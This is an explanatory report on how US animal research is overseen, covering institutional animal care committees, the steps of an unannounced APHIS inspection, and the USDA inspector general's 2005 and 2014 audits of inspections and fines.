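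### Would another committee have approved the same experiment?

The best-known study of committee decisions is *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (Plous and Herzog, 2001). Plous and Herzog recruited a random sample of 50 committees, each of which sent in three animal behaviour protocols it had recently reviewed. Another committee then reviewed each protocol again. The two sets of approval decisions were statistically unrelated. Reviewers also found serious faults in 61 percent of the 150 protocols, such as text they could barely understand, poor design, or a weak justification for the type and number of animals.

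Defenders of the system objected in *Science*, which had published the study, that the second committees did not know the researchers and sometimes lacked expertise in the species or familiarity with the forms. Most of the disagreement consisted of requests for more information. Plous and Herzog replied that the second committees had rejected 17 protocols outright, 16 of which the home committees had approved. They added that the review process needs re-examination if reviewers can judge reliably only when they know the researcher.

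The data support a narrower conclusion than "no better than chance" suggests. According to Hansen and colleagues, the home committees had approved 98 percent of the 150 protocols, or all but about three. Even if the second committees rejected all three, their other 14 rejections were of protocols approved at home. With so few refusals by the home committees, the study could hardly have found strong agreement about what to refuse. The difference in strictness is more informative. Committees rejected about 11 percent of strangers' protocols and at most 2 percent of their own. Missing background knowledge may explain some of that gap, but one would also expect a gap if people go easier on colleagues.

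A high approval rate doesn't prove much by itself, because a committee can demand changes and then approve the improved version. Neuralink's committee sent back or held up most new protocols at first, but its final approval rate could be close to 100 percent. Researchers would need to compare first drafts with approved protocols to see what the review achieved.

### Researchers in the majority

Hansen and colleagues examined the committee rosters that the 25 institutions with the most NIH funding had filed by September 2010, and had usable data for 21. The average committee had 23 members. On average, 67 percent of them were animal researchers, 15 percent veterinarians, 10 percent outsiders, and 8 percent nonscientists who belonged to the institution. Animal researchers also held 93 percent of the chairs. Massachusetts General Hospital's committee, for example, had 26 animal researchers and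 two outside members.

At least one author worked for PETA, but the counts come from the institutions' own filings and are easy to check. Hansen and colleagues' interpretation is less certain. They argue that researchers hesitate to criticize colleagues who will soon vote on their own protocols, especially since members usually vote openly. This is plausible, but they did not test whether committees with more researchers approve more experiments, and left that question for future work.

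All 21 institutions were universities, hospitals or nonprofit research centres. Their rosters were available because institutions with PHS funding file them with NIH, which is subject to freedom of information law. Privately funded companies don't file these rosters, so outsiders know much less about committees that only the Act requires.

### What members talk about

*How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) screened 662 studies published between December 2012 and June 2024 and found only 12 that met its criteria. Six were American, and four of those had the same first author. The literature was already thin when Varga reviewed it in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* (2013). Budda and Pritt noted in *Evaluating IACUCs* (2020) that little had been published in journals about how an institution should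 measure its committee's performance.

The most useful finding in the 2025 review is a gap between what committee members report and what they do. Most American members surveyed said they searched thoroughly for alternatives to animals. But transcripts of 87 discussions at ten American committees, along with application forms and decisions from other countries, showed that reviewers only occasionally brought up replacing animals. They spent more time on refinement, which means making an experiment less harmful, for example through better housing or anaesthesia. They also discussed harms more often than benefits, and American committees rarely assessed whether a study was scientifically sound.

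Some of this follows from American law, which makes a committee responsible for minimizing pain, not for deciding whether an experiment is worth doing. Veterinarians also made more comments per person than most other members, and they know most about care. Members' motives may matter too. Some said in the survey that they had joined to keep the committee from obstructing their research. In separate interviews, members said they looked less closely at a study's quality when they trusted the applicant's expertise.

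Approval also covers only a plan, and the surgeon who used BioGlue on a monkey at Davis departed from an approved protocol. Many institutions therefore check on experiments after approval, for instance by sending staff to compare a procedure with its protocol as it happens. *Institutional animal care and use committee postapproval monitoring programs* (Pritt and Smith, 2020) reports that the practice began more than 20 years ago and is now widespread, though still controversial. The federal rule does not require it by name, so a company can rely on its six-monthly inspections, when the operating room may be empty. APHIS's citations are further evidence of how committees perform, and the USDA's inspector general counted them in a 2014 audit.

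### Should employees judge their colleagues?

Supporters of local committees argue first that the members have useful expertise because they know the building, the species and the people. Mohan and Huneke, in *The role of IACUCs in responsible animal research* (2019), say that a well-run committee uses a flexible, science-based programme to help researchers through the regulations, while putting humane care first. In the survey that Milford and colleagues reviewed, most American members also thought that a committee inside the institution could focus on local needs.

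Critics answer that people who know animal research may not know how to avoid it. Pippin and colleagues note that the law requires no expertise in the field under review or in methods that could replace animals. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine wants committees to consult subject experts when judging a search for alternatives, and to end approval of new protocols by a single member. Outside experts could supply the missing knowledge while local committees stay in place. The current rule already lets a committee invite them, though they cannot vote.

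The arguments about presence and cost are harder to answer. A committee is at the laboratory all year, and it can stop an experiment that an APHIS inspector may not interrupt. It also spares the government paperwork. If 1,000 laboratories each wrote ten new protocols a year, a federal office would have to review 10,000, many of them in specialties its staff had never worked in. Laboratories do that work instead, and faculty surveys put animal committees among the heaviest administrative burdens, according to the *2018 Animal Research Survey Report* (2018) from COGR, an association of research universities. Many institutions evidently cut back on review when the law lets them. Of the 94 that answered the report's question on renewals, 47 percent had stopped renewing protocols for species outside the Act where no other rule required it.

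Some researchers think the committees are too powerful. In The Scientist's *How Regulation Hamstrings Animal Research*, a neuroscientist with three decades of experience called them a larger threat to medical progress than animal rights activists. Such anger suggests that the committees don't approve everything without trouble, but one complaint is weak evidence about committees in general.

The main safeguard against favouritism is the outside member, who sees far more than the public does. *Open Transparent Communication about Animals in Laboratories* calls this member's role powerful, but warns that intimidation is likely when one person is both the only outsider and the only nonscientist. Hansen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which outside members said they felt intimidated or ignored. The public may not know who represents it. Lisa Jones-Engel, a former committee member who now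 advises PETA, argues in *Hold Animal Use Committees Accountable for Their Failures* that institutions have no good safety reason to keep members' names secret.

The obvious remedy is to add outsiders, which eleven specialists from several countries suggested in Ormandy, Weary and colleagues' *Animal Research, Accountability, Openness and Public Engagement* (2019), although one cautioned that greater numbers would not guarantee more varied views. Sweden has gone much further. *Approved Ambiguities* (2025) explains that the country's six regional committees belong to the national Board of Agriculture, not to the laboratories. A lawyer with experience as a judge chairs each committee, and scientists and laypeople divide the other twelve seats equally. Anyone can request the applications and decisions.

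Milford and colleagues describe a pilot study of 18 documents from the six Swedish committees, in which the reasons for decisions were often vague. In another Swedish study, with 74 committee members, some described a harsh climate in meetings, and the lay members who spoke for animals had the worst experience. Both studies are small, and neither compares Swedish decisions with American ones. Independence keeps employees from voting on their colleagues' work, and public records let outsiders see what a committee decided, but neither seems to be enough to make a committee explain why an experiment is worth the harm.

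## An unannounced inspection, from arrival to published report

About once a year, a government veterinarian visits the laboratory to look at the animals and check the committee's work. APHIS inspectors follow USDA's *Animal Welfare Inspection Guide* (2025), a manual that explains the Act's rules without adding to them. Some of its steps are required, but it leaves much to the inspector's judgment.

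Suppose the company testing bone screws in rabbits also keeps pigs and macaques, and is due for a routine inspection, which covers its animals, premises and records. (Since 2019, many laboratories with AAALAC accreditation have had only a focused inspection.)

### Choosing the day

Section 2146(a) of title 7 requires the Secretary of Agriculture to inspect each research facility at least once a year. The Act sets no such minimum for zoos or dog breeders. APHIS decides how often to inspect them based partly on their past compliance, according to its *AWA Inspection and Annual Reports*.

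Under the guide, "each year" means each federal fiscal year, which runs from October to September. A laboratory could therefore be inspected in October 2024 and not again until September 2026, almost two years later, and still meet the schedule.

Before the visit, the inspector reads the company's past inspection reports, its last animal count and the details of any open investigation. Inspectors should vary the season of their visits from year to year if they can. The company gets no notice, but it may have some idea of when to expect a visit, because inspectors ask businesses that are closed to the public for their "optimal hours", usually four-hour blocks on three days a week when someone will be there to let them in. A dog breeder who works alone needs these hours more than a laboratory with staff on site all week, but a laboratory that agrees to them also learns when an inspector is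 likely to come.

In 2018 APHIS tried giving some facilities advance warning of inspections. Daley reported in *USDA to Warn Some Facilities Ahead of Animal Welfare Inspections* that Bernadette Juarez, then head of the agency's animal care programme, had written to regulated organizations about a pilot that would combine announced and surprise visits. Juarez argued that warnings made inspections more efficient and improved the treatment of animals, but said only that they would apply to "certain situations involving certain facilities." The change did not last, and the current guide defines both routine and focused inspections as unannounced, except for some visits to lift a suspension.

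Juarez had a point about efficiency, because an inspector who finds nobody there has wasted the trip. But advance notice would also give a laboratory time to clean cages, treat a sick animal or complete missing records.

### At the door

The inspector shows a badge, explains the visit and waits for a company representative, who must accompany the inspector throughout. The company may telephone APHIS to check the inspector's identity. If the company insists on photocopying the government ID, the inspector treats that as a refusal.

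If nobody is there, the inspector calls every number on file and waits 30 minutes, or up to an hour if someone is on the way. After that, the inspector leaves and cites the company for an "attempted inspection". Exceptions include funerals and outbreaks of contagious disease.

Section 2146(a) also gives the Secretary access "at all reasonable times" to a laboratory's premises, its animals and the records it must keep. Under APHIS's regulations, this means a reasonable number of hours between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. on weekdays. The regulations also require the company to let inspectors copy records and photograph violations, and to provide any information about its business that APHIS requests to enforce the Act.

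If the company refuses, the inspector asks once, "Are you refusing to allow the inspection?" If the answer is yes, the inspector leaves and writes a citation classed as critical. Admitting one official but turning away a colleague also counts as a refusal. Inspectors don't force their way in. The government can fine the company, order it to comply, or seek a federal court order requiring it to comply. Forcibly resisting or interfering with an inspector is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

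A laboratory has no licence to lose, so for a company that can afford the fine, the court order is probably the more serious threat.

### Why no warrant is needed

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and government inspectors normally need a warrant if a business will not let them in. The Supreme Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, on the reasoning that anyone who enters such a trade expects the government to look. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a Brooklyn junkyard that dismantled cars, it set three conditions for inspections without a warrant:

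- the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry;
- inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work;
- the law must be an adequate substitute for a warrant, by telling owners that inspections will happen and by limiting their time, place and scope.

The leading case on the Animal Welfare Act is the Seventh Circuit's *Lesser v. Espy* (1994). Craig and Marilyn Lesser ran a Wisconsin company that bred rabbits and sold them to research institutions. The USDA found violations there, and the department's judicial officer, who decides appeals, raised their fine from $9,250 to $9,750, according to the case summary on animallaw.info, a legal database. The officer also held that the Lessers had objected too late to the lack of a warrant, and that the objection was wrong in any case. The Seventh Circuit considered the constitutional question and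 upheld the inspections.

The Act meets the three conditions. Congress had declared an interest in the humane treatment of research animals. A breeder who knew an inspector was waiting for a warrant could clean the cages in the meantime. Owners can learn from the Act who may come and what they may examine, and the Act limits visits to reasonable times.

The Lessers were licensed dealers, however, not a laboratory, and the decision binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The reasoning should extend to laboratories, which have the same duty to give access under the same section. A company challenging an inspection could cite *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), in which the Supreme Court said it had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. The Court refused to add hotels. Laboratories are a stronger candidate because detailed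 federal rules have covered their animal work for decades, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

### Among the animals

Inspectors follow the laboratory's own hygiene rules, or stricter ones if those are weak. To come within five feet of a macaque, they must wear a respirator, a full face shield, gloves and coveralls, because macaques can carry a herpes virus that kills people. If an infection risk keeps an inspector out of a room, the inspector can look through a window or direct someone inside who is holding a video camera. The company may not set stricter entry rules for inspectors than for its own staff.

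The inspector counts the animals of each species and compares the totals with the company's records. For animals that are hard to count, such as guinea pigs that pile on top of one another, the two figures should agree within 10 percent. The inspector also asks about animals in quarantine or at another site. The final count covers only the animals the inspector checked on that visit, so it misses any that arrived and died between visits, as many did at Neuralink.

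The inspector looks for signs of pain or illness but does not diagnose the animals. A rabbit in pain may hunch and hide, and a monkey may stop grooming. The inspector also checks cages, food stores and operating rooms, watches staff handle the animals, and may watch an operation to see whether the surgeons keep it sterile.

Inspectors also ignore rats and mice bred for research unless these endanger a covered animal. The guide gives the example of rats with an infectious disease sharing the air in a room with rabbits. The inspector can then cite the company for the risk to the rabbits, but not for the condition of the rats.

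### What an inspector may not do

Section 2143(a)(6) prohibits interrupting research during an inspection. USDA gives its inspectors a broader instruction that they may not tell a laboratory to stop research "under any circumstances", even if the laboratory should have registered and has not.

The rule on removing animals is nearly as strict. An inspector may confiscate or humanely kill an animal that is suffering because a laboratory broke the rules, but only if the laboratory no longer needs the animal for research. APHIS must first try to notify the laboratory and ask it to treat the animal or put it down, and the inspector can act only if the laboratory refuses.

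If one of the company's pigs has an infected wound halfway through a study, the inspector can cite the company, tell it to get veterinary care for the pig and give it a day to comply. The inspector cannot take the pig away while the research still needs it. An inspector could remove an animal in the same condition from a dog dealer after giving the dealer a chance to help it. The Act does not say who decides when research no longer needs an animal. In practice the company has most of the relevant knowledge, so an inspector would find it hard to dispute the company's judgment.

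Inspectors also avoid telling a laboratory exactly how to fix a fault. The citation describes in general terms what the laboratory should achieve, and the laboratory chooses the method.

### Protocols and records

After the walk, the inspector turns to the protocols. Some are compulsory reading:

- protocols for any animals that caused concern during the walk;
- protocols in which animals have pain or distress without relief;
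- protocols with exceptions to the Act's standards that the committee approved;
- protocols that an inspector cited last time.

An inspector can generally skip a protocol that an APHIS veterinarian has read in the past year. The inspector then picks five of the remaining protocols, trying to include different species and risky procedures such as surgery, toxicity tests and restrictions on food or water. A company with five or fewer remaining must show them all. The inspector records the selection on a worksheet, a useful precaution because the inspector general's auditors have found inspectors skipping protocols.

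The inspector compares the protocol with medical records and surgical logs to see whether researchers followed it. If the protocol requires that rabbits get painkillers for two days after surgery, the log should show that they did. The inspector might also ask animal care staff what the protocol requires, or who looks after the rabbits on weekends.

Researchers can make some changes to an experiment without committing a violation. Under a policy the committee has approved in advance, a researcher can use more animals without a new vote, or switch to another anaesthetic after consulting a veterinarian. Changing from surgery that ends in death to surgery from which the animal wakes always needs new approval.

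The inspector then checks the committee. Its minutes should show who attended and what members decided, and its six-monthly reports should be on file. Inspectors can ask to interview members or read their emails, but the guide calls these supplementary, so a company can probably decline.

Every laboratory needs a plan for emergencies such as fires or power cuts. In this review, the inspector checks that the plan covers the required topics, but APHIS does not intend to judge how well it would work.

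If the inspector wants to take away copies of protocols or committee minutes, the company should get 24 to 48 hours to black out proprietary information. The inspector can still read the originals on site.

### What a sample can miss

The following numbers are an invented illustration. Suppose the company has 200 protocols, researchers have departed from 10 of them, and the inspector reads 20 at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the 10 is

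1 − C(190, 20) / C(200, 20) ≈ 66 percent,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*.

If researchers departed from only two protocols, the chance that the inspector sees at least one of them falls to about 19 percent. The first is left out of the sample with probability 180/200, and the second is then left out with probability 179/199. Multiplying these gives an 81 percent chance that the inspector sees neither. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the inspector would have to read 155 of the 200 protocols.

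Real inspectors do better than this at finding problems in the painful or unusual experiments that they must read about first, but worse at finding problems in ordinary ones. If 15 of the 20 protocols an inspector reads are mandatory, only five come from the other 185. Even if the inspector picks a different five each year, an ordinary protocol has about a 1 in 12 chance of being picked in the three years before the committee must review it from scratch.

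An inspector who selects a protocol may still miss a departure from it. The surgical record at Davis left out the BioGlue, so an inspector comparing it with the protocol would have found no mismatch.

### Writing the citation

At the end, the inspector holds an exit interview and goes through each problem with the company, which can offer further evidence. If a missing painkiller record turns up in another file, the inspector can change or drop the citation before finalizing the report.

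Each citation identifies the rule, describes the fault, explains why it matters and normally sets a date for correcting it. In a typical example, APHIS veterinarian Lauren Murphy cited an Ohio State University agricultural research site after a focused inspection because someone had changed a protocol without the committee's prior approval (Murphy, 2025, *Inspection Report*).

The class of a citation depends on how much harm the fault did and whether the harm is still going on.

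| Class | What it means | Time to correct | Return visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Any other breach of the rules | Realistic for the fault, occasionally up to a year | Usually the next inspection |
| Repeat | Same rule cited at the last inspection, or three times in three years | No new deadline | At the inspector's discretion |
| Critical | Serious harm to an animal, or a grave act such as refusing an inspection or falsifying records | Depends on the fault | Depends on the fault |
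| Direct | A critical fault that is seriously harming an animal during the inspection | 14 days at most, often one | Within 14 days |

If a monkey died last month because staff mishandled it, the inspector would issue a critical citation. If the inspector finds a monkey with a broken leg and nobody has sought veterinary care, the citation is direct. The difference is whether the harm is past or ongoing, so a direct citation does not necessarily involve a worse injury than a critical one.

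A failure by the committee is harder to classify as critical. Under the guide, not meeting for a year is critical only if there is documented harm to an animal. Without such harm, a committee that stopped working altogether could receive an ordinary citation.

Inspectors must photograph direct, critical and repeat violations where possible, along with any that the company is likely to dispute. They delete pictures that they don't attach to a citation, so APHIS may have no images of conditions that an inspector considered acceptable.

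### Re-inspection and appeal

The company should receive the report within five business days unless a supervisor allows longer. The Ohio State report took 12 business days, from August 13 to August 29, 2025. If the report includes a direct citation, the inspector normally delivers it by hand and must return within 14 days, even if the company fixed the problem on the spot. For any fault, the Act requires APHIS to keep returning as necessary until the laboratory has corrected it. The company can ask in writing for more time to correct a fault, but not if the citation is direct.

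A company that disagrees with a citation first raises it with the inspector and can then appeal to a team within APHIS. If the appeal succeeds, APHIS withdraws the report and issues a new one. The new report has no note that it replaces an earlier version, so readers of the public database cannot tell from it that APHIS removed a citation.

Once APHIS has delivered an inspection report, it can remove a citation, but it cannot add one or move an existing one into the repeat, critical or direct class. This protects companies from an inspector who has second thoughts or wants to retaliate against an appeal. It also means that if a supervisor notices a week later that the inspector wrongly classed a violation involving a dying animal as ordinary, APHIS cannot raise the classification.

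### What reaches the public record

The reports that APHIS publishes online leave out researchers' names and confidential business information. In 2017 APHIS took inspection reports and other enforcement records off its website, and it did not restore them until 2020, according to Michigan Humane's *USDA Ends “Teachable Moments” Program*.

For several years, a clean report could also leave out minor violations. From 2016, inspectors could record a small fault as a "teachable moment" instead of citing it. USDA's *Animal Welfare Inspection Guide* (2018) limited this to faults that did not harm animals, that the facility could fix quickly, and that inspectors had not raised at the site in the past two years. Facilities with poor records did not qualify. The American Kennel Club argued that the guidance helped breeders improve and so benefited the animals.

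APHIS did not post teachable moments on its website until 2020, when Congress required it to. Michigan Humane points out that inspections with citations fell by 67 percent between 2016 and 2020, and considers the programme one likely reason. The drop alone does not show that animals were better off, because APHIS had changed what it counted. Fobar (2022) reported in *USDA must now publicly report all animal welfare violations* that Congress then ordered an end to the practice. Since August 1, 2022, inspectors have had to cite every violation, including minor ones. Anyone comparing a laboratory's record across those years should read the old teachable moments, which are still available through the APHIS search tool, alongside the inspection reports.

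A second policy, which spared Neuralink a citation over BioGlue, could hide much more serious violations. APHIS introduced it in December 2017 and has since dropped it. Inspectors would not cite a critical violation if the laboratory found it, fixed it and reported it promptly, as long as the site had a good recent record. For lesser violations, the laboratory did not have to tell APHIS.

There is an argument for rewarding laboratories that report their own violations, since an inspector reading 20 protocols will miss most isolated problems. But APHIS could have waived the penalty and still published the violation.

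Courtesy visits still leave little public record. A company can ask an inspector to visit on an agreed date to give advice, for example on a new building or research proposal. The inspector records the visit in APHIS's internal system but writes no inspection report. Before June 2025, there might be no report even if the inspector saw an animal suffering. APHIS (2025) announced that from June 20, inspectors who found a direct violation at a registered or licensed facility would end the visit and begin a focused inspection. They then cite all the violations they have seen and return unannounced to check that the company has fixed them.

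Lesser faults found on a courtesy visit stay off the record, which seems a reasonable trade-off for getting companies to ask for help. An inspector who has arrived for an unannounced inspection cannot turn it into a courtesy visit.

### What "97 percent" measures

APHIS carried out 5,255 routine inspections in 2025 and found about 97 percent of sites "substantially compliant", according to the American Kennel Club, which takes the figures from the USDA's budget request for fiscal 2027. APHIS also carried out about 328 focused inspections. The 97 percent figure covers every kind of business under the Act. In fiscal 2024, APHIS made a little over 1,200 unannounced inspections of research laboratories. If that number held steady, laboratories made up about a fifth of the 2025 total, and the percentage mostly describes breeders, dealers and exhibitors.

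A "substantially" compliant site can presumably still have some violations, so the share of sites with a citation may be higher than the other 3 percent. A laboratory also counts as compliant if the inspector found no serious problem in the animals present and the protocols selected during the visit, whatever happened in the rest of the year.

APHIS's count of routine inspections can include visits that were not complete examinations of a working laboratory. Inspectors file a report as a routine inspection even when a company refuses entry, when harassment cuts the visit short, or when they examine a site that has no animals that day. Such cases may be rare.

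## The inspector general's audits of 2005 and 2014

The inspection guide sets out what an APHIS inspector should do at a laboratory. Auditors from the USDA's Office of Inspector General (USDA OIG) accompanied inspectors to see what they do in practice, and published their findings in 2005 and 2014.

### What an inspector general can do

The office is part of the department but works independently of the agencies it audits. According to USDA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), the office's mission is to make the department's programmes more efficient and effective, and to prevent and detect fraud, waste and abuse in them. Most of its work concerns financial matters, such as stolen food benefits and false crop insurance claims.

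An audit ends in nonbinding recommendations. APHIS replies to each one with a plan and a deadline. If the auditors accept the plan, they record a "management decision", and APHIS should then carry out the plan within a year and send the paperwork to the department's chief financial officer. The auditors may not look at the problem again until their next audit of the same subject, which for laboratories came nine years later.

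### How the auditors worked

For the 2014 audit, USDA OIG staff accompanied government veterinarians on inspections of 29 facilities in 11 states. The fieldwork ran from July 2011 to April 2013. The auditors also interviewed committee members, read minutes, protocols and animal logs, and reviewed penalties from fiscal 2010 to 2012. The earlier audit, USDA OIG's *APHIS Animal Care Program Inspection and Enforcement Activities* (2005), covered 16 facilities in California, Maryland and New York and drew on interviews with 30 of APHIS's 65 veterinarians and their supervisors.

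The auditors did not choose laboratories at random in either audit. In 2005 they picked laboratories that inspectors had cited in recent years, and 15 of the 16 did painful experiments without pain-relieving drugs. In 2014 they picked sites using five factors: painful experiments without such drugs, past violations, numbers of animals, public complaints and the results of the 2005 audit. The error rates at these sites therefore can't be applied to the 1,100 or so laboratories then registered.

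The 2014 sample is better evidence about inspectors because it included 20 veterinarians, and APHIS had only 55 nationwide in 2011. The sampled veterinarians knew that auditors were watching, so they were probably at least as careful as usual.

### What the inspectors skipped

The guide in force at the time required veterinarians to sample a laboratory's active protocols, including those whose animals were no longer there. They also had to sample protocols that had become inactive in the past three years and check the annual report. Eighteen of the 20 veterinarians left out at least part of this and told the auditors they did not have time for all of it.

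That figure overstates the problem. The most common omission, by 14 veterinarians, was failing to sample old protocols. The auditors thought the three-year requirement was excessive for laboratories visited every year and recommended cutting it to one year.

The omission by three of the veterinarians matters more. They chose protocols only for animals they had seen on the walk through the building, so if a laboratory finished a study in March and they came in June, they would not have read the protocol. Another veterinarian, who routinely compared such protocols with the laboratory's records, said she occasionally found departures from the protocol and cited them.

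The 2005 auditors had found the same habit. Two veterinarians told them that they read protocols only for animals present on the day of the inspection. One of them also did not look at records of guinea pig deaths, some of which were from overdoses that laboratory staff blamed on a badly calibrated injection device. Other inspectors said they relied on "good faith" and chose their samples from lists the laboratories gave them, without checking that the lists were complete.

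APHIS promised in 2005 to emphasize proper sampling more. The three veterinarians in the 2014 audit knew the rule but did not follow it, so another reminder was unlikely to help much. Inspectors also did not have to record which protocols they had read, which left their supervisors with little to check.

### Errors in annual reports

Thirteen of the 29 laboratories in the 2014 audit had put animals in the wrong pain category or could not produce records to support their annual reports. Inspectors cited none of them for it. Nationwide, they cited fewer than 6 percent of facilities for this kind of error over three years.

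One Texas laboratory reported most of its monkeys and other primates as animals whose pain it relieved with drugs, regardless of what had actually happened to them. The laboratory admitted this to the inspector, who did not cite it or ask for a corrected report.

Some errors were large enough to distort the national figures. Three laboratories included 129,982 bats and 14,329 wild rodents from field studies, which they did not have to report. These animals equal about 15 percent of the auditors' corrected national total of 971,029 for fiscal 2010. The inspectors who reviewed the three reports missed the errors.

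A further problem is that APHIS had companies with several sites combine all their animals in one report. Eight of the 29 facilities belonged to organizations operating in more than one state, and two of the eight could not separate the figures for the site the auditors were visiting. One said its numbers for each species covered three to seven sites, so no inspector could check them against the animals at one site. Neuralink's laboratories in California and Texas share a registration number, and an inspector at either would have the same difficulty if the company filed only combined figures.

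The 2005 results were worse. Thirteen of the 16 laboratories had misreported their numbers, nine of them by reporting too few animals. One in New York reported three primates, the number it had bought that year, and left out another 42 that it had used in research. A large laboratory in California based its reported total of 24,000 animals on a survey that an estimated 75 to 90 percent of its researchers had answered.

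The share of laboratories with reporting errors fell from 81 percent to 45 percent between the two audits. Part of the fall may be because the 2005 auditors chose laboratories with repeated citations. But the 2014 auditors also counted animals listed in the wrong pain category as errors, which should have raised their figure. Reporting probably improved, though nearly half of the large or troubled laboratories audited in 2014 still made errors.

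The raw reports still include animals that the Act does not cover. Rise for Animals' *First Look* (2026) counted more than 1.9 million animals in the reports for 2025, over a million of them fish.

### Full inspections of empty laboratories

Some inspectors were short of time while others were inspecting laboratories that had no animals. From fiscal 2001 on, APHIS made at least 500 full inspections of 107 facilities that had not used, handled or transported a covered animal for more than two years. Eighteen of these facilities had not done so for 12 or 13 years.

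These facilities could have asked for inactive status, which brought a shorter inspection, but only eight did. None cancelled its registration. An APHIS official said the facilities worried that registering again would be a burden, although APHIS could process an application in four or five days. APHIS's guide required a full inspection of every active facility each year.

The waste was small. The auditors estimated that the 500 visits cost at least $115,000, or about $230 each, excluding travel and benefits. The visits averaged about 40 a year over roughly 12 years, and Animal Care's budget in fiscal 2012 was $29 million. Ending them would have freed some days for other inspections, but far too few to solve the shortage of time that the veterinarians described.

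### What inspectors found wrong with committees

The auditors judged the animal care committees by counting the citations inspectors had written nationwide in fiscal years 2009 to 2011. Inspectors had cited 531 of 1,117 facilities for 1,379 violations that the auditors classed as committee failures.

| Subject of the citation | Facilities | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Review of protocols | 288 | 566 |
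| Veterinary care | 277 | 456 |
| Six-monthly inspections | 118 | 173 |
| Annual reports | 67 | 86 |
| Departures from protocols | 46 | 57 |
| Yearly review of experiments | 31 | 41 |

These figures cover every registered laboratory, so they avoid the problem of hand-picked sites, but they have other limits. A third of the violations concern veterinary care, which falls under a separate rule and is mainly the job of the laboratory's veterinarian. A committee that misses such a problem has also failed, but differently from one that approves a protocol that doesn't describe how researchers will limit pain.

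Inspectors almost certainly undercounted departures from protocols. They found 57 in three years, or about one for every 59 laboratory inspections, assuming each facility was inspected once a year. Their visits are brief and often take place when no experiment is in progress, and some inspectors did not read the protocols for animals that were no longer at the facility.

Some of the departures from protocol that auditors found were serious. A laboratory in North Carolina had approval to induce diabetes in 10 rabbits, but the researcher used 46, and 21 of them died. The laboratory had also changed the insulin dose, how it was given and how blood sugar was monitored without the committee's approval. In Maryland, auditors saw researchers drop chili pepper flakes into an animal's eyes to make them water, when the approved procedure was to place a few flakes on the cheek below.

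The 2005 audit describes an even larger excess. A California committee had approved about 80 rabbits for producing antibodies, but the laboratory used 1,024. The laboratory had to buy, house and feed hundreds of extra rabbits, so a routine comparison of purchases with approvals should have caught the excess long before an inspector did.

By the 2014 audit, 19 of the 29 laboratories had programmes for checking on experiments after approval. The auditors wanted committees to do more of this checking, especially at laboratories with many violations. The auditors blamed the failures on poor training, careless review of protocols, and committees that did not make monitoring a priority.

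It is unclear whether private companies did better or worse than universities. In 2005, universities made up 33 of the 50 laboratories with the most violations, and the auditors suggested that university committees were less effective. But inspectors pointed out that universities usually have more protocols, more varied ones, and less experienced students. Having more protocols creates more chances to break a rule, and the auditors did not calculate violations per protocol.

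### How a $10,000 fine could become $131

The maximum fine was $10,000 per violation. APHIS used a worksheet to reduce it, partly because the Act requires the agency to consider the gravity of the violation and the business's size, record and good faith.

Suppose a small laboratory with a clean record commits a minor violation that harms no animal. Under the worksheet of February 2012, APHIS could take off up to 43 percent of the maximum for size, 30 percent for the record and 17 percent for low gravity. That leaves $1,000. A quarter off for good faith makes $750, the amount the department's lawyers would seek at a hearing. If the laboratory agreed to settle without one, APHIS took off another 75 percent, leaving about $188. Officials could then take off up to 30 percent more at their discretion:

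$10,000 × (1 − 0.43 − 0.30 − 0.17) × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.70 ≈ $131.

Dealers could get up to 50 percent off for size, and in the auditors' own example, a dealer's fine fell to $39.

Few actual violators got a reduction that large. In 30 settlements from February to September 2012, APHIS set fines 57 to 97 percent below the legal maximum, and 86 percent below it on average. Most of the cases involved serious harm or deaths. The settlements covered every kind of business under the Act, so the average for laboratories alone could be different. A large drug company would presumably get little or no reduction for size, but would still get the 75 percent reduction for settling.

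The auditors had criticized that discount in 2005, when an APHIS enforcement official told them that violators regarded fines as a normal cost of doing business. A university in Illinois with assets of $6.2 billion had settled for $9,400, about $1.50 per million dollars of assets, over violations that included the deaths of a monkey and a pig. APHIS's fines stopped rising with a business's size once its assets passed $100,000, so the agency fined a prosperous dog breeder and a multinational company on the same scale.

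The 2005 audit contains some evidence that fines failed to deter violators. Of the 59 violators the auditors could track after a settlement, 45 broke the rules again. But inspectors cited about half of all research facilities in fiscal 2004, so many violators would have been caught again even if the fines had some effect. Without a comparable group that paid nothing, the figure is not enough to tell how much difference the fines made.

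APHIS cut the settlement discount from 75 to 50 percent for violations after June 1, 2005, and in 2008 Congress raised the maximum fine from $3,750 to $10,000. In February 2012, APHIS restored the 75 percent discount to match its other programmes. The auditors recalculated the fines in the same 30 cases using older versions of the worksheet. The median fine was $12,501 under the August 2011 version and $6,251 under the new one. In 26 of the 30 cases, violators together paid at least $272,298 less than they would have under the worksheet in use during a 2010 audit of dog dealers.

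This comparison applies the $10,000 maximum to every worksheet, including those from years when the legal limit was much lower. It shows that APHIS's discounts had grown more generous, but violators may well have paid more in dollars in 2012 than in 2000, when the maximum was $2,750.

APHIS's second reason for the larger discount was that the department's administrative law judges were setting lower fines than the agency proposed. A small business can claim its legal costs if the government demands far too much. The auditors checked 94 decisions and were not persuaded. In 71 of them, the judge had suspended, revoked or refused a licence or disqualified the violator, often with a fine as well.

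For laboratories, APHIS's argument is stronger than the auditors allowed, because a judge cannot revoke a licence that a laboratory does not need. Excluding those 71 cases and three dismissals leaves 20 decisions, and in 11 of them judges imposed less than the department's lawyers had sought. But in seven of those 11, the fine was at least as high as APHIS's settlement offer, so the risk that a judge would lower the fine did not justify such large discounts.

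The rules also let APHIS interpret good faith generously. A Missouri laboratory killed a chinchilla by running its cage through a washing machine with the animal inside, in water of at least 180 degrees Fahrenheit. APHIS reduced the fine by a quarter, to $3,000, because the laboratory had reported the death itself, had no prior history and had changed its procedures. The auditors would have charged $4,000. APHIS's approach gives laboratories a reason to report accidents, but a $1,000 difference would hardly have mattered to most of them.

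### Old cases and lenient regions

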